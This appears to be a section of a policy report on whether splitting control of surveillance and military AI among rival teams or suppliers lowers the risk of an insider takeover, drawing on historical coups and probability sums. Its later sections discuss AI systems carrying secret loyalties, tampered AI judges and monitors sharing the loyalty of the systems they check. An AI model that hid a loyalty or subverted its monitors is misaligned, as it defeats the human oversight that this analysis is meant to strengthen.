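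Gorbachev was on vacation at Foros in Crimea when the coup began. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin 2004) translates the testimony that prosecutors later collected from the officers. At 4:32 p.m. on 18 August, all the lines in their room went dead except a radio telephone to the nearby government exchange. Staff there told the officers there had been a breakdown, then soon stopped answering. One of the plotters, General Valentin Varennikov, told the watch commander that communications would be off for 24 hours and that the president knew about it.

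The next morning, the relief crew arrived from a resort where they had no radio, television or telephone. A border guard officer told them that their passes were no longer valid and lent them a transistor radio, on which they learned that Gorbachev was supposedly ill. In Moscow, their superior had heard that a rock slide had damaged the cable. He could not telephone his own men until a deputy chairman of the KGB allowed it. That afternoon the officers left with the briefcase, which was useless by the time it reached Moscow because its memory had been wiped.

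The general staff was separate from the KGB, but its officers could reach the president and one another only over lines the KGB ran. Those lines were a common dependency, something that supposedly separate teams all rely on. Tsypkin thinks habit also mattered, because decades of fear had taught the officers and their superiors to accept the KGB's interference.

Tsypkin thinks the plotters gained very little control. There is no evidence that they gave a briefcase to Vice President Gennady Yanaev, their nominal leader, who was drunk throughout the coup. Well-informed sources suggest that the commanders of the missile forces, navy and air force agreed to block the plotters' orders, and that operators in Moscow switched off the two remaining briefcases. If so, technical staff obstructed the plotters rather than the ruler.

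Sokov disagrees in *Controlling Soviet/Russian Nuclear Weapons in Times of Instability*, concluding that the head of the KGB, the defense minister and the chief of the general staff were together able to take control of the arsenal from the president. The system's designers had to allow for a nuclear attack that killed the president, so if his briefcase stayed out of contact for long enough, the other two briefcases gained some of its powers. When the plotters cut Gorbachev's communication lines, the system treated him as lost. They put nuclear forces on higher alert on the morning of 19 August. A submarine commander later said that all the Northern Fleet's strategic submarines went on alert. A navigator at an airbase near Khabarovsk recalled seeing men from the 12th Main Directorate load nuclear weapons onto aircraft, which he could not remember happening before. The air force's commander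 openly opposed the coup but could not prevent this.

Sokov's evidence for the alert comes from a few witnesses, and the details of the command system are still secret. He does not know whether the plotters could have launched missiles without a warning of an enemy attack. The two accounts may also describe different times, since the alert came early on 19 August and the operators may have switched off the other briefcases later. But if the navigator's memory is right, the men who held the warheads obeyed the plotters, and separate custody did not help Gorbachev.

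The Los Angeles Times' *Bush, Soviet Official Offer Reassurances on A-Arms* (1991) quotes the Soviet foreign minister's assurance that the structure of military command had not changed in any way. The American senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev about it in Moscow on 2 September and was not reassured, according to the National Security Archive (2021). Valentin Stepankov, one of the prosecutors, concluded that the top generals and the KGB had controlled the nuclear forces and that the briefcase was nonessential, The Moscow Times reports.

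After the KGB used its control of Gorbachev's bodyguards and telephones against him, he and Boris Yeltsin divided that control. In September 1991 the bodyguards moved from the KGB to a separate service, and in December Yeltsin put government communications under another new agency. Sokov notes that one person no longer controlled both. Vladimir Putin later returned electronic eavesdropping to the KGB's main successor, the FSB, but put government communications under the separate Federal Protection Service, which supplies his bodyguards. The head of that service therefore has much the same combination of powers that the KGB used against Gorbachev, but not the KGB's other powers.

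### Missiles in Ukraine without the codes

The breakup of the Soviet Union tested whether possessing a technical system means controlling it. Ukraine had Soviet strategic missiles on its territory, and some officers in charge of strategic weapons there swore allegiance to the new state. Sokov reports that this gave Ukraine the ability to use the missiles and aircraft, but apparently not to arm the warheads.

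Moscow's codes were only a temporary barrier. Experts in the Strategic Rocket Forces thought Ukraine could take operational control of the nuclear weapons in nine months. Ukraine's own specialists advised against trying, partly because the country would have had to produce and maintain nuclear weapons by itself, and it lacked the factories and laboratories to do so. The cost of those facilities helped Moscow, as the codes did, and Ukraine eventually gave up the weapons.

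If an interior ministry's operators seized its data center, they might be in a similar position for a while, holding the machines but lacking the updates or approvals that come from elsewhere. A ruler could use the delay to send soldiers, whereas Moscow needed the delay to last until it could reach an agreement.

### Turkey's encrypted phones

Turkey's leaders relied on one state body to protect their calls and another to intercept other people's. The research council, TÜBİTAK, developed encrypted mobile phones in 2011, and senior officials began using them in December 2012. The telecommunications authority, TİB, had overseen interception on every network since 2005. In principle, neither body could listen to the officials' encrypted calls on its own, because only TÜBİTAK's engineers had the keys and only TİB's staff had access to the calls.

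In 2018 a court in Ankara found that the two groups had worked together. According to Turkish Minute's *Top court upholds sentences of former TİB, TUBİTAK executives in espionage case*, the courts held that people who made the phones gave the phones' serial numbers and encryption keys to TİB staff. The targets included Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who was then prime minister, the head of the intelligence service, the chief of the general staff and several ministers. The top appeals court upheld the sentences of 20 of the 28 defendants. Fifteen people got 37 years and six months each for espionage and membership in a terrorist organization, and an official who had also deleted data got more than 44 years.

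The government says the operators belonged to the movement of the preacher Fethullah Gülen, which it blames for the failed coup of July 2016. The movement denies involvement. Daily Sabah (2015), a pro-government newspaper, reported that prosecutors accused the 28 of spying and trying to overthrow the government. The sentences that Turkish Minute lists as upheld were for terrorism, espionage and destroying data, not for attempting a coup.

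Critics of the government explain the intercepted calls differently. The Middle East Forum's *Disclosure Reveals Highest Echelon of Turkish Government Involved with Criminal and Terrorist Networks* links them to criminal investigations and says that one of Erdoğan's advisers who used a secure phone was a suspect. The appeals court dated some of the wiretapping to the last months of 2013, when a corruption investigation implicated relatives of four ministers and Erdoğan's own children. Tapping those phones could have been espionage or police work, depending on who had authorized it, and the engineers could have been plotters or witnesses.

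The verdicts don't settle this, because the courts had changed too. In 2015 a court acquitted eight people, including former TÜBİTAK vice president Hasan Palaz, of involvement in bugging Erdoğan's office, according to Daily Sabah's *Two Gülenists jailed for bugging Erdoğan's office* (2015). At a later trial, Palaz received a 12-year sentence for forging documents and tampering with evidence, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Jail terms given in Erdoğan's office bugging case*. By the time of the 2018 espionage verdict, the government had dismissed more than 4,000 judges and prosecutors. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a teacher whom Turkey had convicted mainly because he allegedly used an encrypted messaging app, according to Euronews (2023). His case did not involve the phones, but all 20 upheld sentences included the charge of belonging to a terrorist organization.

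Erdoğan's government had distrusted TİB, its wiretapping center, since well before the coup attempt. Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkey shuts down telecommunication body amid post-coup attempt measures* quotes a minister who wanted to move the staff to another building in 2015: "We don't know where the cables from that building reach." His remark suggests that the government knew very little about what the center's operators could do.

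On 17 August 2016 the Turkish government closed TİB and gave its powers to the telecommunications regulator, BTK. The government's *Decree with Force of Law No. 671* (2016) transferred staff only after they were cleared of links to banned groups. It also let the prime minister's office order urgent measures that network companies had to carry out within two hours, with a judge reviewing them afterwards. The government also suspected BTK's own staff and dismissed 196 of them at the same time, according to NDTV (2016).

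Turkey responded to the alleged collusion with a purge and a shorter chain of command. It did not set up another agency as a check. This may have made sense if disloyal people had infiltrated both TÜBİTAK and TİB, because they could have infiltrated a third agency too.

The plotters of July 2016 relied on soldiers rather than friendly engineers. The soldiers occupied the Ankara headquarters of Türk Telekom, Turkey's main telecom operator, and 28 of them later received life sentences, according to Daily Sabah (2018). This might mean that plotters need troops even when they have sympathizers on the technical staff, or perhaps few sympathizers were left, since prosecutors had charged the alleged network at TÜBİTAK and TİB a year earlier.

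### China breaks up its Strategic Support Force

China first concentrated control of its military's technical systems and then divided it. In December 2015 Xi Jinping created the Strategic Support Force from space, cyber and electronic warfare units that had belonged to several departments. It later took over the military's main communications network. *A Disturbance in the Force* (Dahm, 2024) estimates that it had 200,000 to 250,000 personnel, at least a tenth of China's armed forces. The force's commander was responsible for the satellites and networks that every other commander used.

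On 19 April 2024 Xi Jinping abolished China's Strategic Support Force. The Aerospace Force, the Cyberspace Force and the new Information Support Force, which runs the networks, now report directly to the Central Military Commission. The government did not explain the decision.

Outside analysts have suggested three main reasons. One is political control, the reason given in the title of The Strategist's *'Four services and four arms' lifts CCP control over information warfare* (2024). The Jamestown Foundation's *Planned Obsolescence* (2024), by John Costello and Joe McReynolds, points out that a flatter structure makes it harder for rival centers of power to form and gives the commission direct control of resources that every other part of the military needs. Costello and McReynolds also think Xi may have planned the force as a temporary home for units that were not ready to stand alone.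 The force's operations staff had the same rank as the space and cyber headquarters it was meant to direct, and nobody fixed this.

Corruption is another possible reason for the breakup. The force's commander, Ju Qiansheng, disappeared from public view in 2023 amid rumors of an investigation, and Li Shangfu, the defense minister whom Xi fired that year, had once been a senior officer in the force. Costello and McReynolds think such scandals probably hastened the breakup. Wuthnow (2025), in *A New Step in China's Military Reform*, doubts it because Li's offenses came from a later job, Ju reappeared without being charged, and Xi did not close the Rocket Force, whose corruption was worse. The point about Ju is weaker now because, according to The Diplomat, he missed two major events in 2025 and has not appeared in public since.

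Wuthnow's own explanation is efficiency. The space and cyber units kept doing the same work in the same places with little coordination from above, so the headquarters was a layer of management with no clear use. The headquarters may also have kept bad news from the top. The force's leaders might not have told Xi enough about the balloon program before an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

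These readings overlap more than the debate suggests. A headquarters that hides embarrassing facts from its ruler is both inefficient and a political problem for him. Still, there is no public evidence that the force's leaders ever threatened Xi, so the case cannot show that breaking up the force prevented a coup.

Xi divided control among three forces but did not set them up to check one another. The Cyberspace Force cannot launch satellites, and the Aerospace Force does not run the military's networks. If the Information Support Force withheld its services, the other two would have trouble replacing it and might need its networks to coordinate a response. Xi no longer has to fear a single commander who controls all these systems, but he still depends on each force.

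He also has more people to supervise. Wuthnow warned that Xi had little time for information warfare, that the commission lacked members with technical expertise, and that the new forces could become smaller fiefdoms whose leaders still hid bad news. Purges have since left only Xi and one general on the commission, and they have reached the new forces too, which suggests that dividing the force did not make Xi trust its leaders. The Information Support Force's political commissar, Li Wei, lost his seat in the national legislature in February 2026, according to Firstpost's *China removes nine military officials ahead of annual political meeting*. CSIS's *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* lists all four support forces among the parts of the military affected.

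### Russia's rival cyber agencies

Russia's FSB, foreign intelligence service (SVR) and military intelligence (GRU) all have hackers who do similar work. In 2015 and 2016 two groups of Russian hackers broke into the US Democratic National Committee's computers. CrowdStrike, the security company that investigated, saw no sign that they had cooperated or even knew about each other, although they stole some of the same passwords. The US government later attributed one group to the GRU and the other to the SVR.

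The duplication wasted effort and gave the defenders two intruders to notice instead of one. It could still suit a president who distrusts his spies, because he can compare what two agencies tell him. The comparison works only if the agencies have not agreed on a story, and rivals are less likely to agree on one.

In December 2016 the FSB arrested two officers from its cyber unit, the Center for Information Security, on suspicion of treason. Sergei Mikhailov was one of the unit's leaders, and Dmitry Dokuchaev worked under him. The FSB also arrested Ruslan Stoyanov, an investigator at the security company Kaspersky Lab, and a businessman, Georgy Fomchenkov. In 2019 closed courts sentenced Mikhailov to 22 years and Stoyanov to 14. Dokuchaev got six years and Fomchenkov got seven, after both made deals with prosecutors.

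The charges reportedly concerned information that reached the United States about Pavel Vrublevsky, a payments entrepreneur who had accused Mikhailov of treason for years. Some Russian journalists suspected instead that the officers had told the Americans about the GRU's election hacking, or that rivals in the security services wanted to destroy a competing unit. The trials were secret, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. Dokuchaev's loyalties look especially confusing because in March 2017, while he was in a Russian jail for allegedly helping the United States, American prosecutors charged him with directing the theft of data from Yahoo.

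If the officers were guilty, having several cyber agencies did not stop them from passing on secrets for years. If they were innocent, the FSB may have lost some of its most experienced investigators because of rivalry. Either way, the FSB itself arrested them, so the case offers little evidence that one agency will catch another's traitors.

### How far the cases agree

Dividing control seems to have prevented misuse best where the dangerous act was rare and easy to recognize. No crew is known to have launched a nuclear missile without orders. This might have been true under looser rules too, since presumably few crews wanted to launch one, but locks and separate custody at least made an unauthorized launch harder.

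Dividing control worked less well when the teams had something in common. In 1991 they shared a telephone network. In Turkey, if the court and the government are right, the engineers and the wiretappers shared a loyalty. A ruler who recruits all his operators from his own clan or party may create such a bond, which could help them cooperate against him as easily as for him.

Rivalry between the agencies that shared control was less dangerous than rivalry between armed forces has been, probably because technical agencies have no troops of their own. American officials argued about the custody of nuclear weapons for 14 years without any fighting, while Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) went to war over a plan to merge them. The consequences were harsher in Russia, where the losers went to prison, but even there the capital stayed calm.

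The effect on speed depended on what was divided. Keeping warheads apart from missiles slowed launches so much that both superpowers largely abandoned the practice. Wuthnow expects the breakup in China to speed up cooperation because it removed a headquarters between the specialists and the commanders who needed them.

These four cases cannot show how often such outcomes occur. The report includes them because something went wrong or became public, and agencies that have quietly checked each other for decades leave little public record. The cases also lack a comparison group of states that kept similar systems under one command. Much of the evidence is secret or comes from sources with a reason to lie, including plotters, prosecutors and governments that had just survived a coup attempt. China's new forces have not yet faced a crisis.

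A single case can still refute a general claim, and the telephones at Foros show that separate chains of command are not enough to keep control divided. The successes are harder to apply to surveillance systems. A nuclear warhead can deter while sitting in a locked bunker for thirty years, but a surveillance system has to run every day, so its operators need the kind of access that nuclear custodians have spent decades trying to deny to everyone.

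## Would rival AI teams make an insider takeover less or more likely?

Rival teams make an insider takeover less likely if each needs the others' consent for any drastic step, and more likely if each can take that step alone. A ruler who hires three teams instead of one without requiring that consent may be worse off. Even a consent requirement protects him less than it seems to, because the teams usually share suppliers, buildings and friends. Palace guards sometimes stop a disloyal rival, but it is uncertain whether engineers would.

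### Four ways to divide the work

A ruler could hire duplicate teams, each able to run the whole system. If one team stopped working, he could turn to another. He could also compare what the teams told him.

He could instead divide the work by function, so that one team runs the cameras, another intercepts calls and a third runs police communications. Xi Jinping broke up the Strategic Support Force this way. No team controls everything, but if one refuses to work, nobody else can do its job.

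Joint authorization lets the teams do routine work freely but requires several of them to approve certain actions. Finally, the ruler could put one team in charge and have another watch it.

A ruler can also combine duplicate teams with a rule that both must approve some changes. For example, two camera teams might each make daily repairs alone but need each other's approval to replace the face-recognition model.

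### Three teams and a 2 percent risk

Suppose each team has a 2 percent chance of turning against the ruler in a given year, independently of the others. The 2 percent is illustrative, since nobody has measured how often such teams turn.

If any of three duplicate teams can take over alone, the ruler is safe only while all three are loyal. His yearly risk is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9 percent, nearly three times the 2 percent risk from a single team. If two of the three must agree, the risk is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or 0.12 percent. If all three must agree, it is 0.02³, or 0.0008 percent.

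But a team that can withhold its consent can also block the ruler. If each team also has a 2 percent chance of refusing to cooperate, the two dangers mirror each other:

| Teams that must agree | Yearly risk of a takeover | Yearly risk that teams block the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 5.9% | 0.0008% |
| Two of three | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| All three | 0.0008% | 5.9% |

Of these rules, only requiring two of three teams prevents any single team from taking over or blocking the ruler. The last column is probably too optimistic, because obstruction is easier and safer for engineers than a takeover. If each team had a 5 percent chance of refusing, the ruler would have a 14 percent chance of being blocked if he needed all three teams, but a 0.7 percent chance if he needed any two.

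Joint approval works only if people read what they approve. Suppose two teams must approve every change, and the second approves nine requests in ten without reading them. A disloyal first team then gets its change through 90 percent of the time, so the risk it poses falls only from 2 percent to 1.8 percent. This is a reason to require joint approval for a few drastic actions rather than for every repair.

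When a ruler divides the work by function, his risk depends on which functions a plotter needs. If a takeover requires all three teams, the risk is again 0.0008 percent. If control of military communications is enough, the risk is 2 percent, and dividing the work has not reduced the danger from that team. In either case, there is a 5.9 percent chance each year that at least one function fails him.

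A watching team that catches four out of five takeover attempts in time would cut a 2 percent risk to 0.4 percent. But if the watchers can also lock the operators out and run the system themselves, they add their own 2 percent risk. That brings the total to about 2.4 percent, which is higher than with no watchers. Watchers are therefore safest when they can see everything but can't change anything, although they can still lie about what they see.

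The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, by Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded facilities outside the nuclear industry. This may be because guards had more opportunities to steal, not because they were less honest than other employees. A team that watches AI operators would also have many opportunities to abuse its position.

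### What supposedly separate teams share

A risk of 0.0008 percent a year means one takeover every 125,000 years on average. No human institution is that dependable. The figure is so low only because the calculation assumes that the teams have nothing in common.

Suppose there is also a 1 percent chance each year of a shared failure, in which someone gains control of something all three teams rely on. If I is the risk when the teams are independent, the total risk is

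0.01 + 0.99 × I.

The risk is 1.1 percent when two teams must agree and 1.0 percent when all three must. The shared failure now accounts for almost all the risk, so requiring a third team to agree hardly helps. Halving the chance of a shared failure would help more, cutting the risk under the two-team rule to 0.6 percent.

Nuclear engineers face the same problem. Plants have spare pumps and generators in case one breaks, but a single cause can disable them all. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, reports that when a plant has not maintained or operated its equipment properly, the increased potential for these common-cause failures is often a substantial part of the resulting risk.

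The Pentagon's experience shows that a state can have several AI suppliers and still depend on one. In July 2025 it hired Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (Albon 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). In September 2026 its technology chief, Emil Michael, said it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model", which was Anthropic's (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The government had blacklisted Anthropic in February, after the company insisted on keeping limits on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human. The contracts with other companies were of limited use until their models were running in the same systems as Anthropic's.

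The Pentagon then added suppliers, but their models still share infrastructure. Models from Google, OpenAI and xAI are all available to staff through one portal, GenAI.mil (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The Maven Smart System, which is used for targeting, also includes several companies' models. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) points out that the data company Palantir owns this platform and licenses it to the military. The Pentagon can replace any of the models more easily than it can replace Palantir. A dictator with three model suppliers and one platform would be in the same position, and the people who ran the platform could interfere with all three models.

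### Different teams, same mistakes

Teams can also share weaknesses without sharing any equipment. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with software. In multi-version programming, several people write the same program separately, the computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer wins. This is reliable only if different versions fail on different inputs.

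Knight and Leveson had 27 students write a program to the same specification, then ran the programs on a million inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed together on about 127 inputs, but they did so on 1,255, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how the teams worked would do little to reduce these shared faults. So a ruler who only puts his AI teams in different buildings should not expect them to make different mistakes.

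In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with coding agents from five vendors, which wrote 69 programs in three programming languages. If the Rust programs had failed independently, there would have been about six joint failures, but The Shape of Code reports 424. The AI programs failed less often overall than the students' had, but they tended to fail together. Rival engineering teams that use similar coding agents may therefore leave similar security holes.

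The models that do the surveillance may share blind spots too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so buying the best available models could make a ruler's teams less independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found similar overlap in forecasting. On 568 questions about future events, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82.

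If all the teams use the same model, having several of them adds very little. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.68 between agents that ran on the same model. With a correlation of ρ, N agents are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten agents are therefore worth only about 1.4. Together they forecast no better than one of them did alone.

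*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) warns that such results depend on the comparison a researcher chooses. Two models may both fail on hard questions and succeed on easy ones, so they will agree more often than chance predicts even if neither influenced the other. The cause of the agreement matters less to a ruler than to a researcher studying it, because plotters who are hard for one system to detect will be hard for the others, whatever the reason.

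These studies measure shared mistakes rather than shared loyalties, and three models could miss the same conspiracy without taking part in it. A shared blind spot makes it harder for rival teams to catch a plotter, while control of a shared platform could let the plotter act through all of them at once. The 1 percent in the example would have to cover both risks, and it may be too low.

### Collusion

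Rival teams can also decide to act together. If a takeover needs both teams, and each has a 2 percent chance of turning independently, the risk is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04 percent. If a team that turns has a 30 percent chance of persuading the other, the risk is 0.02 × 0.3, or 0.6 percent, which is fifteen times higher. In Turkey, if the courts were right, the engineers who held the encryption keys and the staff who could intercept the calls belonged to the same movement, so the need for both groups did not protect the officials.

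A plotter who tries to recruit another team risks being reported to the ruler. If each approach has a 50% chance of being reported, a plotter who needs two partners will approach both without being reported only a quarter of the time. Requiring consent from several teams may therefore deter plotters even if some members of the other teams would be willing to join.

The designs give engineers different chances to talk. Teams divided by function have to talk constantly, because the camera team needs passport photographs and the police need the camera team's alerts. Their conversations therefore look innocent, as a meeting between two colonels in the same army would. Duplicate teams hardly need to meet, so a ruler could treat contact between them as suspicious. Joint authorization brings people together to discuss the decisions that worry him most.

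He could also make collusion less likely by recruiting teams from groups that distrust each other, but he then couldn't recruit everyone from his own clan. The bond that makes his relatives loyal to the family could help them cooperate on behalf of his brother.

### Fewer successes, perhaps more attempts

As in the earlier example of a parallel force, the 2 percent risk from one team might come from a 4 percent chance of an attempt and a 50 percent chance that it succeeds. If rivals cut the chance of success to 30 percent, the risk falls to 1.2 percent.

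But creating a rival team may provoke the existing one, as new forces seem to have provoked armies in De Bruin's data. If the chance of an attempt rises to 7 percent in the first year, the ruler's risk of losing power that year is 2.1 percent, slightly higher than before. If the chance of an attempt then falls back to 4 percent, his risk over five years is about 7 percent, compared with nearly 10 percent without a rival team.

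Whether the resentment lasts therefore matters much more than the first year. If the chance of an attempt stays above 6.7 percent, the ruler is worse off every year than if he had never created the second team. Niger's soldiers were still angry about the presidential guard's privileges long after its creation.

The new team's design probably affects how much the existing engineers resent it. If it can do all of their work, they have good reason to expect dismissal, like an army whose ruler sets up a militia. A new team with a different job threatens them less. A team that monitors them would presumably be unwelcome as well, and new intelligence services were among the forces that raised the risk of a coup attempt in De Bruin's data. But the comparison with armies is limited because angry engineers have no troops. They are more likely to resign, work slowly or refuse to explain the system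 to their replacements than to attempt a takeover.

Rival teams might also discourage attempts. In the earlier example of what loyalty costs, an operator had no reason to join a plot with less than a one in three chance of success, even if his own position was worth nothing to him. If rival teams cut the chance from 50 to 30 percent, he would no longer have a reason to join. But rulers with divided armies face about as many coup attempts as other rulers, perhaps because plotters overestimate their chances or because resentment cancels out the deterrent. Either could also happen with engineers.

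### Would engineers stop a rival?

Duplicate teams start with nearly three times the risk of a single team, so they would have to defeat about two-thirds of one another's takeover attempts just to bring the ruler's risk back to 2 percent. Their ability to do so depends on whether engineers would behave like palace guards.

In De Bruin's account, guards resist because they expect the new rulers to disband them, whereas engineers can usually expect to keep their jobs. By the earlier comparison of a guard commander with an army colonel, an engineer who expected the new rulers to let him keep 80 percent of what he had would resist only if he were more than 80 percent sure of winning.

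If the teams are duplicates, a challenger who takes power with one team's help already has people who can run everything, so he can dismiss the others. Those teams might expect to keep only 20 percent of what they have, which would give them reason to resist even when they were likely to lose. Teams divided by function have less to worry about, because the new ruler will need each of them. So although duplication carries the highest risk of a takeover, it may also give the other teams the strongest motive to prevent one. Nobody has tested this, and engineers with good offers elsewhere might leave rather than resist.

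The dispute over Anthropic offers some evidence of how staff at competing AI companies treat one another. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours after Anthropic's negotiations collapsed, and the two companies' chief executives criticized each other in public. But more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*).

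Employees of Google and OpenAI had also written an open letter asking their own leaders to refuse the same uses that Anthropic had. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures by late February, and Nolan reported nearly 900 by 10 March. The letter accused the government of playing the companies off against each other by making each fear that its rival would give in first, according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*.

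These employees were expressing an opinion in a democracy, which is very different from joining a plot. They were a small fraction of the two companies' staff, and their letter did not stop OpenAI's deal. But it suggests that engineers at rival firms may share professional values that soldiers in rival forces do not. A ruler who expects a second team to carry out orders the first refuses may find that some of the second team refuse too.

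### Could they see a plot in time?

Soldiers often notice a coup because troops start to move. But The Strategy Bridge quotes De Bruin as saying that plotters who can coordinate extensively in advance may not need to move troops, and can just announce that they have taken power. Engineers leave even fewer visible signs. Gunitsky expects that they could change what a ruler learns without anyone in the palace noticing.

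Duplicate teams have the advantage that the ruler can compare their reports. If two camera networks cover the same road and only one reports an armed convoy, the ruler knows something is wrong with the other. A team that wanted to hide the convoy would also have to stop the other network from reporting it. The ruler can't make this comparison when teams are divided by function, although the phone team might notice some of what the camera team missed.

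Disagreements between rival systems are hard to use as a warning because they happen all the time. If two networks examine the same 10,000 faces a day and differ on 1 percent of them, the ruler gets 100 disagreements a day. One might be a sign of a plot, while the rest come from bad lighting. The teams can reduce the number by using similar models, but then both are more likely to miss the same things.

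Even agencies with many watchers can miss disloyal insiders for a long time. In Stanford News' *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds*, Sagan notes that the CIA, the NSA and the FBI have all had serious cases. He adds that events that are unlikely on any given day become likely over time. A 2 percent yearly risk compounds to about 33 percent over twenty years, and a 5.9 percent risk to about 70 percent.

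### Who decides which team is lying?

When one AI engineering team accuses another of sabotage, the ruler may have no way to judge, because both teams' accounts will be too technical for him. He could more easily check an army's claim that the palace guard is plotting, for example by sending someone to count the tanks. Each AI team also has an interest in discrediting the other. The ruler will end up purging loyal people if he believes every accusation, but he gains little from having rival teams if he never believes any.

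A third team could settle disputes by majority vote, but its members would then have considerable power, since both sides would need their support. The majority could also be wrong if two teams made the same mistake, and such joint failures were common in the software experiments.

The ruler might ask an AI model to decide. Kim and colleagues tested models as judges of other models' answers and found that judges tended to accept wrong answers that matched their own. The judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. An AI judge could favor one team's system in the same way even without tampering. If someone had tampered with the judge, whoever controlled it would be making the ruler's decision.

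The ruler would do better to ask for evidence he can check himself. If the teams disagree about whether a convoy is on a certain road, he can send a soldier to look. This won't help with a dispute about who changed a setting three months ago, but it may cover the most urgent cases. For such checks, he still needs people he trusts outside the technical teams.

### Rival systems that fight each other

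When a ruler divides his armed forces, a coup attempt is more likely to turn into a civil war. Software teams without weapons cannot start one, but they could shut down each other's systems. The ruler might lose his cameras, phone records and police communications in the same hour.

This could happen by accident if each team has software that automatically locks out a rival it suspects. With three teams, there are six ways for one to lock out another. If each of the six has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm every month, the chance of at least one wrongful lockout in a year is about 51 percent. A team that suddenly loses access may also think a takeover has begun and lock out a rival in response.

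Armed machines would be more dangerous. Commanders in Niger said in 2023 that they did not want their forces to kill each other, and such reluctance can keep a coup from turning into a war. Two rival teams' drone fleets would not hold back in this way unless someone had designed them to. They could also exchange fire before the ruler could find out which side was loyal.

Slower responses would reduce these dangers. A system could raise an alarm on its own but need human approval before disabling anything. That delay would also help a real plotter, who might need only an hour. Every design involves this tradeoff, but for surveillance systems the slower response seems wiser, because false alarms will be much more common than takeovers.

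### The case for several suppliers

In a Forethought paper, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy military AI from several independent providers, so that no provider could stage a coup by subverting its own systems. They call this the balance of production. They add that if all the manufacturers design or control their weapons with AI from the same company, that company could still subvert every weapon. The state therefore needs several AI developers as well as several manufacturers.

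Suppose three suppliers each provide a third of the army's drones, and each has a 2 percent chance of having built in a secret loyalty. The chance that at least one supplier is disloyal is 5.9 percent, compared with 2 percent for a single supplier. But a disloyal supplier would control only a third of the drones, and the others could resist. Dividing the supply therefore raises the chance that some of the drones are disloyal but greatly lowers the chance that all of them are. This makes the ruler safer if a third of the drones cannot take the capital, but less safe if the other two-thirds stand aside, as armies often have during coups.

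Several independent developers could also have their AI systems monitor one another. An AI from the same developer would be an unreliable monitor, because it might share the secret loyalty of the system it was checking.

Forethought also proposes dividing the work inside each developer. Different teams would control different stages of a model's development, and several people would review all the code. Staff would record a digital fingerprint of the finished model and store it in several safe places, so that anyone could later check whether somebody had altered the model. This kind of joint authorization suits engineers because it applies to a few important steps and not to daily repairs.

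Independent suppliers also protect a ruler when one of them refuses to cooperate. When employees' protests led Google to leave Project Maven in 2018, Palantir took over its contract. According to Michael, the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified work off Anthropic's models by September 2026, roughly seven months after the blacklisting. In late October, Toh and Mullins doubted that the military had freed itself from Anthropic's technology. Even on Michael's account, seven months is a long time for a ruler facing an imminent uprising, though a ruler with no alternative supplier would have waited longer.

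A larger staff can also make insiders less dangerous. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, notes that a small guard force may not have enough people for a two-person rule. He adds that, against three attackers, one traitor among five guards could be disastrous, while one among twenty should not matter much. This applies to AI operators only if the traitor needs other people's help, because an administrator who can disable the system alone is just as dangerous among twenty colleagues as among five.

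Different versions of a program often fail together, but Ron and colleagues cite work by Les Hatton which found that several versions can still be usefully more reliable than one. A second team can therefore be worth having even if it is not perfectly independent.

### The case against rival teams

A ruler who adds teams to protect himself from disloyal operators may not have enough people he trusts to staff them. In the earlier example, the ruler's ethnic group had 200 qualified members and the system needed 150 operators. Three complete teams would need 450, so he would have to hire most of them from other groups and would end up with more disloyal operators.

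Having more operators also raises the chance of a leak or sabotage. If each operator has a 0.1 percent chance of betraying the ruler in a given year, the chance of at least one betrayal is about 14 percent with 150 operators and 36 percent with 450. Most such betrayals would fall far short of a takeover, but one person who sells the list of informants can do serious harm.

Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards at nuclear sites could make the sites less secure. One of the new guards might help the attackers, guards might leave the work to one another, and managers might take greater risks because they felt protected. A ruler with three AI teams might likewise feel safe enough to dismiss the officials who can still do the work by hand. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of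 Sagan's three mechanisms.

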